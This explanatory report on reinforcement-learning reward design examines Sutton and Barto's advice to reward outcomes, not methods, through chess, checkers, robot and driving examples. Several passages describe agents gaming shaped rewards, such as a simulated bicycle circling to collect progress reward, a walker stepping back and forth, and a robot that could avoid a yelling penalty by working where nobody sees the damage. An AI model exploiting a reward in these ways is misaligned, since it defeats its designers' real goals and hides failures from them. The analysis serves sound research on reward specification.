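# Should a reward say what to achieve, or also how to achieve it?

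## What does the advice say, and what do its terms mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, without anyone showing it the right action for each situation. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play board games, robots that walk and, more recently, language models.

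The best-known advice on designing a reward comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018), the field's standard textbook. They advise that a reward should specify what the designer wants the program to achieve, and should not include the designer's ideas about how to achieve it. Practitioners often go against this advice, which this report calls the maxim, even though it sounds obvious. One reason is that the word "how" covers two quite different things.

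### A chess program, piece by piece

For example, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

In chess, the learning program is the agent. The situation it faces (the textbooks say "state") is the position on the board, an action is a legal move, and one whole game is an episode. After every action the agent receives a reward. The natural choice is 0 for every move until the game ends, then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This reward is outcome-only, meaning that it depends only on the result.

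What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of the rewards from now until the end of the episode:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

In a won game, every reward is 0 except for a single 1, so the return equals the result. In many tasks, designers discount later rewards, multiplying each by $\gamma$ (a number between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step counts for $0.9^9$, or about 0.39.

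The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. In AlphaZero a neural network takes in the position and puts out a probability for each move. The same network puts out a second number, its estimate of the final result to be expected from that position. This is the value function. At the start the network's parameters are random and the play is aimless. Before each move the program runs a search through simulated continuations, guided by the network, and the search yields somewhat better move probabilities than the network alone. After the game, training pulls the network's value estimate $v$ towards the actual result $z$ and its move probabilities $p$ towards those of the search, $\pi$. Apart from a term that keeps the network's parameters small, the quantity to minimise is

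$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p$$

The result $z$ is the only verdict on the play that ever comes from outside the program.

Reward and value are easy to confuse, and the maxim depends on the difference. Value is a prediction of future reward, and experience can correct it. Suppose the program wins its opponent's queen on move twenty. The reward for that move is 0, but a trained network's value estimate will usually jump, because positions with an extra queen usually end in wins. If the queen was bait, a good value function's estimate may drop instead.

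A reward like the one in chess is also sparse: it is zero at almost every step, so an untrained agent rarely receives anything else. Chess is a fairly mild case because every game ends and, in self-play, one side's loss is the other's win. A robot arm that earns a point only when it gets a key into a lock may move about for weeks without earning one. Sparse rewards are a major reason designers are tempted to break the maxim.

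### What a reward can express

The larger claim behind the maxim is the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Sutton in 2004 and works out when it is true. The paper treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories, where a history is the full sequence of what the agent observed and did. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent such a goal if and only if the preferences obey five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, one of which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Under the fifth, putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the strength of preference between them by a factor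 that depends on that step, which is where discounting comes from, but may not change it in any other way.

Some goals violate the fifth axiom. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that faces two situations and can take either of two actions in each. The designer accepts any policy that takes different actions in the two situations and rejects any that takes the same action in both. No reward computed step by step can express this goal, because whether an action is acceptable in one situation depends on what the agent does in the other.

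For the maxim, though, it matters more that the hypothesis allows goals about how the agent acts as well as where things end up, because a history includes the agent's actions. Abel and colleagues deliberately allow such goals. One of their tasks is to reach the goal *safely* within thirty steps or, failing that, to get to a subgoal within twenty.

They also note that designers have used rewards both to define the task and to leave "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. In effect, the maxim is that designers should use the reward to define the task and should find another way to help the agent learn.

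### The maxim and its footnote

The passage is on pages 53 and 54 of the textbook, just after the reward hypothesis. Sutton and Barto say that the rewards must truly indicate what the designer wants accomplished. The reward, they say, is the wrong place to give the agent "prior knowledge about how to achieve what we want it to do." A chess program should be rewarded only for winning, and not for subgoals such as taking the opponent's pieces or controlling the centre of the board. Otherwise it might find a way to take pieces even at the cost of losing the game. The paragraph ends with the maxim in its usual form, that the reward is the designer's way of communicating to the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved."

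A footnote to the passage is easy to skip, and it changes the sense a good deal. Better places for this kind of knowledge, Sutton and Barto add, are "the initial policy or initial value function, or in influences on these." So they are not asking anyone to throw away what they know about chess. A designer who believes that a queen is worth about nine pawns can write that belief into the value estimates with which the program starts, or can start the policy off with a liking for sensible moves. Training will then revise the belief wherever games contradict it. A belief written into the reward gets no such correction, since the reward is the standard by which training corrects everything else. (AlphaZero used neither device. It began from random parameters.)

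### Two meanings of "how"

The two lines quoted from the main text differ slightly in meaning. "Prior knowledge about how to achieve" something is knowledge of what works. "How you want it achieved" could also cover wishes about the agent's conduct that have nothing to do with what works. For example, a family with a cleaning robot wants it to clean the floor without breaking the vase, even though sparing the vase doesn't help clean the floor.

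A reward for capturing pieces is a solution hint, which rewards something the designer values only because it should lead to the outcome. A penalty for breaking the vase expresses a requirement on means, which covers conduct the designer wants or forbids for its own sake.

Philosophers would speak of instrumental and terminal goals, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use those words to give the solution hint a formal shape. Let $r$ be the reward that expresses what the person really wants, and $V_*$ the value function of the best possible policy. A stated reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if, up to scale and an added constant,

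$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some $\beta$ above 0 and no larger than 1. In chess terms, the designer has taken part of a number that belongs in the value estimate and paid it out as reward. Real hints are messier, because they contain what the designer *believes* about value, which may be wrong, and Marklund and colleagues say themselves that the definition is probably too strict for real settings. It does catch the main idea, which is that a hint is a forecast in the place of a goal.

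Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether something is valued for itself or as a means to something else. In their example, an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes the taste and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

If the designer is available, we can ask whether they would still care about a feature if the agent reached the outcome without it. A chess program that wins without capturing anything has done all that its designer wanted, so the reward for captures was a hint about how to win. A robot that cleans the floor but breaks a vase has not done all that its designer wanted, so keeping the vase intact is part of the goal. Shi and Knox (2026) propose a similar test in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. The designer lists every objective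 of the task and keeps asking why each one matters until only fundamental objectives remain. For example, "avoid traffic" becomes "reduce travel time", and "drive safely" becomes "reduce collisions".

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, offer a different check, which is to consider what happens when an agent strongly optimises the reward. People want a car to save fuel and avoid collisions. If the reward weighs these correctly, an agent may trade some of one for more of the other and still improve the drive as a whole. But if the reward includes a bonus for keeping to the centre of the lane, the agent can accumulate that bonus while the drive as a whole gets worse.

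The question assumes that we know what "the outcome" is, but a designer can always redescribe the outcome as a clean floor as well as an intact vase, which makes the requirement on means part of the result. This does no harm, because redescribing the outcome doesn't change the fact that the vase matters and the captured knight doesn't. It is harder to apply the question when the designer has never settled why a feature is in the reward. Knox and colleagues, who sorted the published rewards of self-driving projects in this way, concede that the line is not always clear when nobody has written down the true objective.

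### The textbook's own examples

Sutton and Barto give several small examples of rewards in the pages before the maxim, and some fit it more easily than others.

To train a robot to escape from a maze, they say, researchers often give a reward of −1 for every step before it gets out. Although the reward comes at every step, it contains no knowledge of the route. The return is minus the number of steps taken, so a ten-step escape scores −10 and a fourteen-step escape −14. If the designer wants a quick escape, this reward specifies exactly that goal. In an exercise a few pages later, the designer instead gives +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and the robot shows no improvement. Every escape, however slow, earns the same return of 1, so the reward does not favor speed.

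Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a real example of a solution hint for the same kind of task. The agent gets +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. From ten steps away, the direct route earns 10 points. Stepping back once and then forward again earns an eleventh, so the best policy is to keep moving back and forth and never reach the goal. Knox also tries 0 for steps towards the goal and −1 for all others. This removes the incentive to delay, but it works only if the designer was right about which steps lead to the goal, and it fails if the goal moves.

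Whether the walking robot's reward describes what to achieve or how to achieve it depends on what the designer wants. The reward at each step is proportional to the robot's forward motion. If backward motion counts as negative, the rewards add up to the net distance forward, which is the outcome itself for a designer who wants distance. If the designer instead wants the robot to reach a particular doorway, rewarding forward motion is only a hint, and a poor one if there is a wall in between. A robot that rolls or hops can also cover the same distance, so a designer who wants it to walk has a requirement about means that the reward leaves out.

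Jerky motion is the most doubtful case. A robot arm earns +1 for each object it picks up and places, and loses a little at each moment according to how jerky its movement is. Suppose that every object arrives on time but the arm jerks throughout. An operator will mind if the jerking wears out the arm or the objects are eggs, but the operator's concern is then the wear or the eggs, and jerkiness is only a proxy for them. If the designer added the penalty because smooth arms drop fewer objects, it is a hint, since the +1 already rewards objects that arrive. The formula is the same in both cases. For cars, Shi and Knox trace "drive smoothly" back to passengers' discomfort. The case for counting smoothness is stronger there because, as Knox and colleagues point out, a reward that ignores passengers' experience may well produce hard acceleration and jerks.

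The remaining example is a robot that earns +1 for each empty soda can it collects. The textbook suggests that one might also give it negative rewards "when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it." The bumping penalty is a requirement on means, because the owner will object to scratched door frames even if the robot brings in every can. The yelling penalty is harder to classify, since a robot could avoid it by working only where nobody can see the damage. Sutton and Barto suggest these penalties one page before they warn against rewarding the "how", so they can hardly have meant the warning to cover them. Their main sentence is about prior knowledge, and their one example of a mistake is a solution hint, so the warning is better read narrowly, as advice to keep beliefs about what works out of the reward. The maxim leaves open whether a requirement on means belongs in the reward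 or would be safer somewhere else.

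## Where did the advice come from?

Sutton and Barto's warning about a program that takes pieces and loses the game has a precedent from the 1950s. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, one of the first to improve by playing, had no reward for winning. Samuel wrote a checkers player for the IBM 701 computer in 1952, finished a version that learned in 1955 and published an account of it in 1959.

### A checkers program that counted pieces

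To choose a move, Samuel's program searched through possible continuations and gave a score to each position where the search stopped. It then worked backwards from those scores, on the assumption that it would always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. The score was a weighted sum of features of the position:

$$V(s) = c\,p(s) + w_1 f_1(s) + w_2 f_2(s) + \dots$$

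Here $p(s)$ is the piece advantage, which compares the program's pieces with its opponent's, counts kings for more, and favours trading pieces when the program is ahead. Learning adjusted the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and so on, but not $c$, which Samuel fixed at a large value.

In today's terms the score is a value function, and the program trained it by comparing its own scores. After each pair of moves, it shifted the score of the earlier position towards the score that a new search gave to the later one. Sutton and Barto, who discuss the program among their case studies, see in this an early form of temporal-difference learning, in which a learner corrects each prediction by means of the next one. The simplest version of the rule is

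$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)]$$

where $S_t$ and $S_{t+1}$ are successive positions and $\alpha$ is a small step size.

They also find a fault in Samuel's method. If the program scores every position at 5, the difference in the brackets is always zero, so the program corrects nothing even though won and lost positions get the same score. A reward for the result prevents this, because a won game has to end at +1 and a lost one at −1, and learning carries those values back to earlier positions. Samuel saw the danger and hoped the large fixed weight on piece advantage would prevent it. The fixed weight makes useless scores less likely, but the adjustable weights can still settle at values that cancel the fixed term.

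During long runs of self-play, Samuel's program sometimes got worse, and it improved again only after he set its largest weight back to zero. He thought it had been stuck in a local optimum. Sutton and Barto suggest that its scores may have become consistent with one another while having little to do with winning. Even so, the program learned to play better than average, and fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable".

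Samuel had put his belief about pieces into the value function, where the textbook's footnote recommends putting such beliefs. But he also prevented training from changing that belief, and the program had no results to learn from, so the belief served as the program's goal, which Sutton and Barto describe as improving its piece advantage. In checkers, piece advantage is closely correlated with winning, which is probably why the program played as well as it did.

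The textbook doesn't connect the chess warning to Samuel's program. In the case study, Sutton and Barto object that nothing tied the program's scores to the results of games, but they don't mention the maxim. They report that they recognised the link between their early work on temporal-difference learning and Samuel's program only after doing that work. They were fully aware of the link by 1981, long before they wrote the book, so the program may have influenced the warning, though no influence is documented.

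### One result, many decisions

Learning from results alone is about as old. In the early 1960s Donald Michie described MENACE, a tic-tac-toe player made of matchboxes. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. The operator drew a bead at random to choose each move. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used or took some out, depending on the result. The weakness of this outcome-only reward was that every move in a won game gained credit, including any blunder the opponent had failed to punish.

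Marvin Minsky named this difficulty the credit-assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). A success may depend on many decisions, and the learner has to work out how much credit each one deserves. A program that wins a forty-move game, for example, receives only one reward for all forty choices. Minsky also described a "plateau problem", in which a learner may wander for a long time without any sign that it is getting closer to its goal. Sutton and Barto connect this problem with sparse rewards.

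A learner can deal with both problems by producing its own intermediate signals. Psychologists had found that a stimulus that regularly accompanies food can start to act as a reward itself, and Minsky suggested that this finding was connected to Samuel's program. A value function works in the same way. When a good move raises the estimate, the rise can strengthen the choice of that move long before the game ends. Sutton set out temporal-difference learning as a general method of prediction in 1988, and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon drew wide attention to it in 1992. Advice to reward only the win is much easier to follow when the learner has a method like this for giving earlier moves credit for the win.

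The other way is for the designer to hand out more rewards, and in the 1990s some roboticists argued that they had no choice.

### The roboticists' case for richer rewards

In her MIT doctoral thesis, *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (1994), Matarić argued against minimal rewards and cited a 1990 paper by Sutton as an example. She granted that a simple reward reduces the designer's bias, but she thought it also handicaps the learner, and that the handicap is crippling for a robot in the physical world. Such a robot has unreliable sensors and time for only a limited number of trials, and other robots may get in its way. She made the case to machine-learning researchers the same year in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994). In a summary, *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (1996), she added that reinforcement learning already relies on knowledge of the task, which designers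 hide in the reward, often in an ad hoc way. She wanted them to put it there deliberately and systematically.

In her method, the designer gives each goal its own reward and adds them up, so a robot that avoids an obstacle just as it arrives home receives both rewards. The designer also writes progress estimators, which reward or penalise the robot while it is still working towards a goal. For example, a robot carrying an object home might gain a little reward whenever it gets closer and lose a little whenever it moves away.

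Matarić expected progress estimators to help in several ways. Steady feedback would outweigh the occasional false signal from a faulty sensor. A robot that was making no progress could give up and try something else. Lucky accidents would also have less influence on what the robot learned. For example, a robot carrying an object might swerve to avoid an obstacle and happen to enter the home area. If it were rewarded only for arriving, it would learn that swerving is a way to get home.

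She tested this on a group of up to four wheeled robots with grippers, which had to collect pucks and bring them to a home area. Grasping, dropping and avoiding obstacles were built in, as were four larger behaviours: wandering, spreading out, going home and resting. Each robot only had to learn when to use each of these four. It distinguished situations by whether it had a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether its internal clock showed night. These four yes-or-no conditions give 16 situations, so with four behaviours each robot had a table of 64 numbers, all set to 50 at the start.

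Matarić compared three rewards, running twenty 15-minute trials with each. The simplest was given only when a robot dropped a puck at home. The second also rewarded robots for grasping a puck and for waking up at home, and penalised them for dropping a puck or waking up anywhere else. The third added two progress estimators, one for getting closer to home with a puck and one for moving away from a nearby robot. She scored each robot by how much of the correct policy it had learned.

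| Reward | Learning rule | Share of the correct policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Puck dropped at home | Q-learning | At most one third |
| Five events | Running sum of rewards | At least half, about 60% on average |
| Five events and two progress estimators | Running sum of rewards | At least two thirds |

The difference between the first and second rows is hard to interpret because both the reward and the learning algorithm change. The robots with the simplest reward used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each situation, while the others added up the rewards they had received for each pairing of situation and behaviour. The difference between the second and third rows is easier to interpret because only the progress estimators change. The time limit probably matters less than it seems to, because most trials had settled after about ten minutes.

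The scoring method is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the experiment against the maxim. Matarić worked out the correct policy by hand from earlier foraging experiments, and the score measured agreement with that policy, not pucks delivered. She did check separately that the policy performed better than the alternatives, but a robot that found a different, equally good method would have scored lower. The experiment gives fair evidence that hints help robots quickly learn what the designer already knows, but it couldn't have shown whether hints keep them from finding something better.

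Her rewards also mix goals with solution hints, which the maxim treats differently. A robot's owner may want it both to avoid obstacles and to come home, so rewarding the two separately only states two goals. Rewarding the robot for grasping a puck is a solution hint, because nobody wants a puck grasped for its own sake. The estimator for going home is also a hint, but a fairly careful one, because it penalises moving away. The reward in Knox's slides encouraged steps towards the goal without penalising steps back. If the penalty is at least as large as the reward, the robot gains nothing by going back and forth.

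Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti took a similar approach from 1993, using rewards to pass on a trainer's suggestions to a small mobile robot. They called this shaping, a word the psychologist B. F. Skinner had used for training an animal in stages. In reinforcement learning, it has come to mean adding rewards during training to make a task easier to learn. Their book *Robot Shaping* came out in 1998, the same year as the first edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook.

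### The maxim in 1998 and in 2018

The maxim already appears in section 3.2 of the first edition of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, in nearly the same words as in the second edition and with the same chess example. The footnote about better places for prior knowledge is there too, and it cites Lin (1992), Maclin and Shavlik (1994) and Clouse (1996), which the second edition describes as early efforts to bring advice and teaching into reinforcement learning. The bibliographical remarks at the end of the chapter have no entry for section 3.2, so the book gives no source for the maxim. The footnote doesn't mention Matarić or Dorigo and Colombetti either. Matarić was certainly answering Sutton, but there is no comparable evidence that the maxim was a reply to the roboticists.

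In the preface, Sutton and Barto recall where the underlying idea of reward came from. In 1979 they were working on a project to explore A. Harry Klopf's theories, and they came to focus on one simple idea in them, "a learning system that *wants* something" and adapts its behaviour to maximise a special signal. If the signal stands for what the system wants, then adding a hint to it changes what the system wants. The maxim follows naturally from that, though Sutton and Barto don't derive it this way.

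In the first edition (1998), the two paragraphs straight after the maxim explain why the source of the reward belongs outside the agent. The goal should be something the agent controls only imperfectly, so that it can't simply decree that the reward has arrived. The second edition drops these paragraphs from the section and opens it with the reward hypothesis, which the first edition lacks. (Its notes credit the hypothesis to a suggestion by Michael Littman, whereas Bowling and colleagues trace it to Sutton in 2004.) As a result, the practical advice now reads more like a consequence of a general theory of goals.

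Some of the examples also changed. The first edition, from 1998, gives two common rewards for a robot escaping a maze, +1 on escape or −1 per step. The second edition lists only the −1, perhaps because an exercise in both editions shows the +1 failing when there is no discounting. In the first edition, the soda-can robot earned a point for each can "collected (and confirmed as empty)". The second edition omits the words in brackets, so the reward no longer depends on the can being empty. The most important change is a new footnote to the maxim, which refers the reader to section 17.4 (pages 469 to 472), a new section that qualifies the advice.

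### From rewards to AI research in general

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) makes a similar point about AI research as a whole. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods of search and learning overtook these programs in the end, as computing power became cheaper. Sutton concludes that "building in how we think we think" eventually fails.

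The essay is by the same author as the maxim and reflects the same distrust of designers' ideas about solutions, but it gives no advice about rewards and its reasoning is different. The maxim is based on the worry that a hint in the reward changes the goal, which can happen with any amount of computing power. The objection in the essay is that built-in knowledge stops being worthwhile as computing power grows. The essay is also stricter, because it advises against relying on the designer's knowledge at all, whereas the textbook's footnote suggests other places to put it.

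David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, all from the same circle, made a bolder claim in *Reward Is Enough* (2021). They proposed that abilities such as perception, memory and language can be understood as helping to maximise reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that has to keep itself fed needs to recognise nuts and remember where it buried them, even if neither ability is rewarded separately. If they are right, designers wouldn't need to reward abilities one by one. This applies the maxim on a much larger scale, but as a hypothesis about intelligence rather than advice to engineers.

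Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, applies Sutton's lesson to the reward itself. The influence is explicit here, since he quotes both the essay and the textbook. He argues that people have to stop writing reward functions by hand, because an agent in the real world will meet far more tasks than anyone can write rewards for. Even the simplest outcome-only rewards contain human decisions. The reward for Go was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but different rule sets give different winners in a few rare cases, so the programmers had to choose one.

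This goes further than the maxim, under which the designer still has to state what the agent should achieve. But Mathewson still expects rewards to come from human judgments, and proposes to collect these in very large numbers and train models of reward on them. He would ask people about outcomes, such as which states an agent should reach, but also about which path it should take to get there. The answers about paths could put people's ideas about "how" back into the reward.

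## Why keep knowledge about solutions out of the reward?

There are four reasons to keep hints about solutions out of the reward. Sutton and Barto give the first, which is that an agent may earn reward for following the hints and still miss the goal. Second, experience can't correct a mistaken hint as long as the hint stays in the reward. Third, a hint discourages methods that the designer never thought of. Fourth, it makes the reward a worse measure of success. All four arguments depend on conditions that often don't hold outside board games, and they count much more against solution hints than against requirements on how the agent may reach the goal.

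### Collecting the hint and losing the goal

Suppose a chess program can choose between two lines of play. Line A captures 3 pieces and wins 60% of games, while line B captures 9 pieces and wins 30%. A win counts +1, a loss counts −1, and there are no draws. On results alone, A scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and B scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the designer adds a bonus $b$ for each captured piece, A scores $0.2 + 3b$ and B scores $-0.4 + 9b$.

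| Bonus per piece | Score of line A | Score of line B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.40 |

Once $b$ exceeds 0.1, line B earns more reward, so a program that has learned perfectly will lose 70% of its games. More training doesn't help, because the program already maximizes its reward.

In general, the bonus reverses the choice when $b$ is greater than $2\,\Delta p / \Delta n$, where $\Delta p$ is the difference in winning chances and $\Delta n$ the difference in captures. This also puts a limit on the damage. A program can capture at most 15 pieces, since the king never leaves the board, so a bonus of 0.01 can't make it give up more than 7.5 percentage points of winning chances. (Discounting makes the bonus count for more, because captures come before the result. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and all the captures fifty steps before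 the end, the threshold in the example falls from 0.1 to about 0.06.)

There is no such limit when the agent can earn the same bonus repeatedly. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides.

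To see how the agent could gain by riding in a loop, suppose, as a simplification, that it earns one point for each metre it gets closer to the goal and loses none for moving away. On each lap of a circle with a radius of 50 metres, it gets about 100 metres closer and then about 100 metres farther away, so it earns about 100 points. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight there earns 1,000 points once. Ten laps earn about the same, and the agent can keep circling to earn more.

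A large reward for arriving doesn't necessarily solve this. In an example from Klassen, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back now give a total of 1, as in Knox's slides, so without discounting, enough repetitions will add up to more than any reward for arriving. The designer can remove this gain by also subtracting 3 for each step back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this fix to a class of added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged.

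Randløv and Alstrøm did get their bicycle to the goal by rewarding progress, although the story is often told as a failure of hints. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that they tuned this reward by hand to get a suitable trade-off between balance and direction. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simple added rewards that aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Such rewards can teach the wrong behavior, but designers can often manage that danger, especially when the failure is as easy to see as a bicycle going round in circles and not as subtle as a chess program slightly overvaluing captures.

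Designers can also keep the hint small. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, give simulated cars a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint they reach and a much smaller one at every time step for staying near the centre of the road. Even with the centring reward at its highest setting, a car must stay perfectly centred for about 1,200 steps to earn as much as it gets for one waypoint.

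The argument also assumes that the designer could have measured the goal and rewarded it directly. Sutton and Barto's own counterexample is evolution. An animal can't observe its evolutionary fitness, so fitness can't serve as its reward, and it can't directly assess the nutritional value of most foods either. Because these outcomes couldn't be rewarded directly, animals evolved a liking for certain tastes, which is a hint that sometimes misleads them.

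### A mistaken hint stays in force

The textbook's footnote recommends putting a belief into the initial value function, not into the reward, and a small example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the designer believes that taking a certain pawn is worth +0.3, but the pawn is bait. Games in which the program takes it average −0.2, and games in which it declines average 0.

If the designer writes the belief in as an initial estimate, and each game moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the result, then after $n$ such games the estimate is on average

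$$V_n = 0.9^n \times 0.3 + (1 - 0.9^n) \times (-0.2)$$

The estimate falls below zero after nine games, and declining the pawn then looks better. After fifty games, the estimate is about −0.197, and the designer's belief has almost no effect on it.

If the designer instead gives the 0.3 as a reward for taking the pawn, each such game returns −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1 on average. The program's estimate settles at 0.1, so it keeps taking the pawn. More games won't correct this, because the estimate is accurate for this reward and the error is in the reward itself.

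This is probably the best of the four arguments, but it depends on the agent's experience being informative. An agent has to test a guess to correct it. Sutton and Barto ran 2,000 small test problems with ten possible actions each, and a learner that always chose the action with the highest estimate found the best action in only about a third of them. In the rest, its first tries of the best action gave low rewards, and it never tried that action again. An initial guess that is too low can go uncorrected in the same way unless the agent sometimes explores.

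The agent also has to reach the outcome occasionally. The robot arm, for example, earns a point only when it gets a key into a lock. Its designer might correctly guess that holding the key in front of the lock is worth 0.5. If the arm fails on its next twenty tries from there, the same updating rule lowers the estimate to about 0.06. The correct estimate is lost because the untrained arm isn't yet skilled enough to get the key in from that position. A reward for getting the key near the lock would have stayed the same despite those failures.

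A hint in the reward doesn't have to be permanent, either. The designer can reduce it as the agent improves. Sisask et al. vary the weights of most of their rewards during training and give the weights to the model as inputs, so a user could later ask for driving that suits a weak preference for the centre of the road. (The weights they trained with never go down to zero, so the user could turn this hint down but not off.)

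*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes another way to revise a reward: adding a learned correction to a handwritten one. In its toy example, a car loses 1 point near an obstacle and earns 10 at the goal. The learned part covers what these rules leave out, such as getting there as quickly as possible. In principle, the correction could also cancel a bad hint. But the method learns from people's preferences, so it would do this only if the people comparing outcomes noticed the problem. If the hint is in an initial value estimate instead, the results of the games are enough to correct it.

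### Learning only what the designer already believes

A bonus for captures puts every way of winning with few captures at a disadvantage. Suppose an unfamiliar line of play wins 60% of games without capturing anything, while the designer's favourite line captures 9 pieces and wins 50%. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, any bonus above about 0.022 per capture makes the favourite line score higher. The designer would then see the program play much as expected, and might take this as confirmation that captures are the way to win.

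This effect isn't inevitable. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that countless rewards can produce the same best behaviour, and that the choice among them strongly affects how fast an agent learns it. A good enough hint would therefore speed up learning without ruling out any solutions. Laud works out that the ideal hint would be an action's "opportunity value", meaning how much better the resulting situation is than the one before. With this added to the ordinary reward, an agent could pick the best action without looking further ahead.

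Computing opportunity values requires perfect knowledge of what every situation is worth, and a designer who had that knowledge would have little need to train anything. In practice, designers base hints on partial knowledge. Laud considers rewards "a natural means of communicating prior knowledge" and favours using them for this, but he accepts that strong, inaccurate advice leads to worse final behaviour.

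How much this matters depends on how far the agent would get without the hint. Laud tested this on a simulated two-legged walker. The designer supplied a rough idea of progress, and the program worked out the size of the extra rewards from its early experience. After 10,000 training episodes, walkers averaged less than 8 metres without the extra rewards and more than 10 with them. The walkers with extra rewards had overtaken the best of the others after 2,000 episodes.

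Any ceiling the hints put on performance here was well above what the unaided walkers reached. But the experiment ended at 10,000 episodes, so we don't know which group would have walked farther after a million. The case against hints assumes that training is long enough for an agent to replace the designer's knowledge with something better. That is reasonable for a program that can play millions of games against itself, but much less so for Matarić's robots, which had fifteen minutes to learn.

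### Losing the measure of success

Designers usually follow training by watching the average return, and hints in the reward make that number hard to interpret. With a bonus of 0.2 per captured piece, a program that switches from line A to line B raises its average return from 0.8 to 1.4, even though the share of games it wins falls from 60% to 30%. Returns also can't be compared across different reward designs. The same play along line B earns 0.5 with a bonus of 0.1 and 1.4 with a bonus of 0.2.

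An easy solution to this problem is to keep a separate score that contains no hints. Laud trained his walkers on one set of rewards and reported the distance they walked. Sutton and Barto describe the same separation in automatic searches for a good reward, where a program trains an agent on each candidate reward and then scores the agent by a "high-level" measure of what the designer wants. The separate score can also use information that the agent never gets. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by treating the designer and the agent as different parties, since the designer may observe more than the agent.

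So this argument shows that hints should stay out of whatever score the designer uses to judge the result, but not necessarily out of the training reward. A designer who uses one score for both has a stronger reason to follow the maxim.

A reward without hints can still be a poor measure of what the designer wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a designer's preferences between outcomes are complex and hard to specify exactly, so in practice the agent optimises an approximation of them. In chess, the reward only has to measure the result of the game. But for a household robot, "the floor is clean" is already a simplification, and a reward based on it can contain no hints and still give a high score to a robot that did its job badly.

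### Why the vase is different

Most of this reasoning doesn't apply to requirements on means. Suppose the designer of the family's cleaning robot adds a penalty for breaking the vase. The penalty will apply for as long as the robot is in use, which is what the family wants. It will also stop the robot from discovering that the fastest route across the room goes through the vase, but the family doesn't want the robot to take that route. The need to measure success accurately is a reason to include the penalty, because without it a run that cleans the floor and breaks the vase scores as well as a run that only cleans the floor.

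Penalizing the robot for breaking the vase also carries some risk of losing the goal. If the penalty is too large, the robot may learn to stay on its charger, where it can't break anything. But the designer can fix this by changing the weights, because the mistake is about how much the vase matters compared with the floor. In the chess example, no positive weight on captures makes the reward match what the designer wants more accurately.

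A more recent bicycle study than the 1998 one, *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), compares two ways of teaching a robot to stay on a trail, which is part of the task in a trail race. One policy trained on runs that ended whenever the robot left the trail, and the other trained with a continuous reward for following it. In simulated tests, both kept to the trail equally well, and the policy trained with the continuous reward was slightly faster (2.73 metres per second against 2.58) and more robust. Because both policies trained with a rule about the trail, the comparison can't show how the rule itself affects speed. But it does show that a continuous reward for how the robot rides need not divert it from the race.

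## What did rewarding only wins achieve in board games?

The case against hints is strongest when an agent can practise long enough to discover what works, as it can in board games. TD-Gammon learned backgammon, AlphaGo Zero learned Go, and AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, all from rewards that depended only on the result of each game. These programs are the best evidence that rewarding only results can work. But their designers did not build them to test that idea, and gave them a good deal of helpful knowledge outside the reward.

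### TD-Gammon

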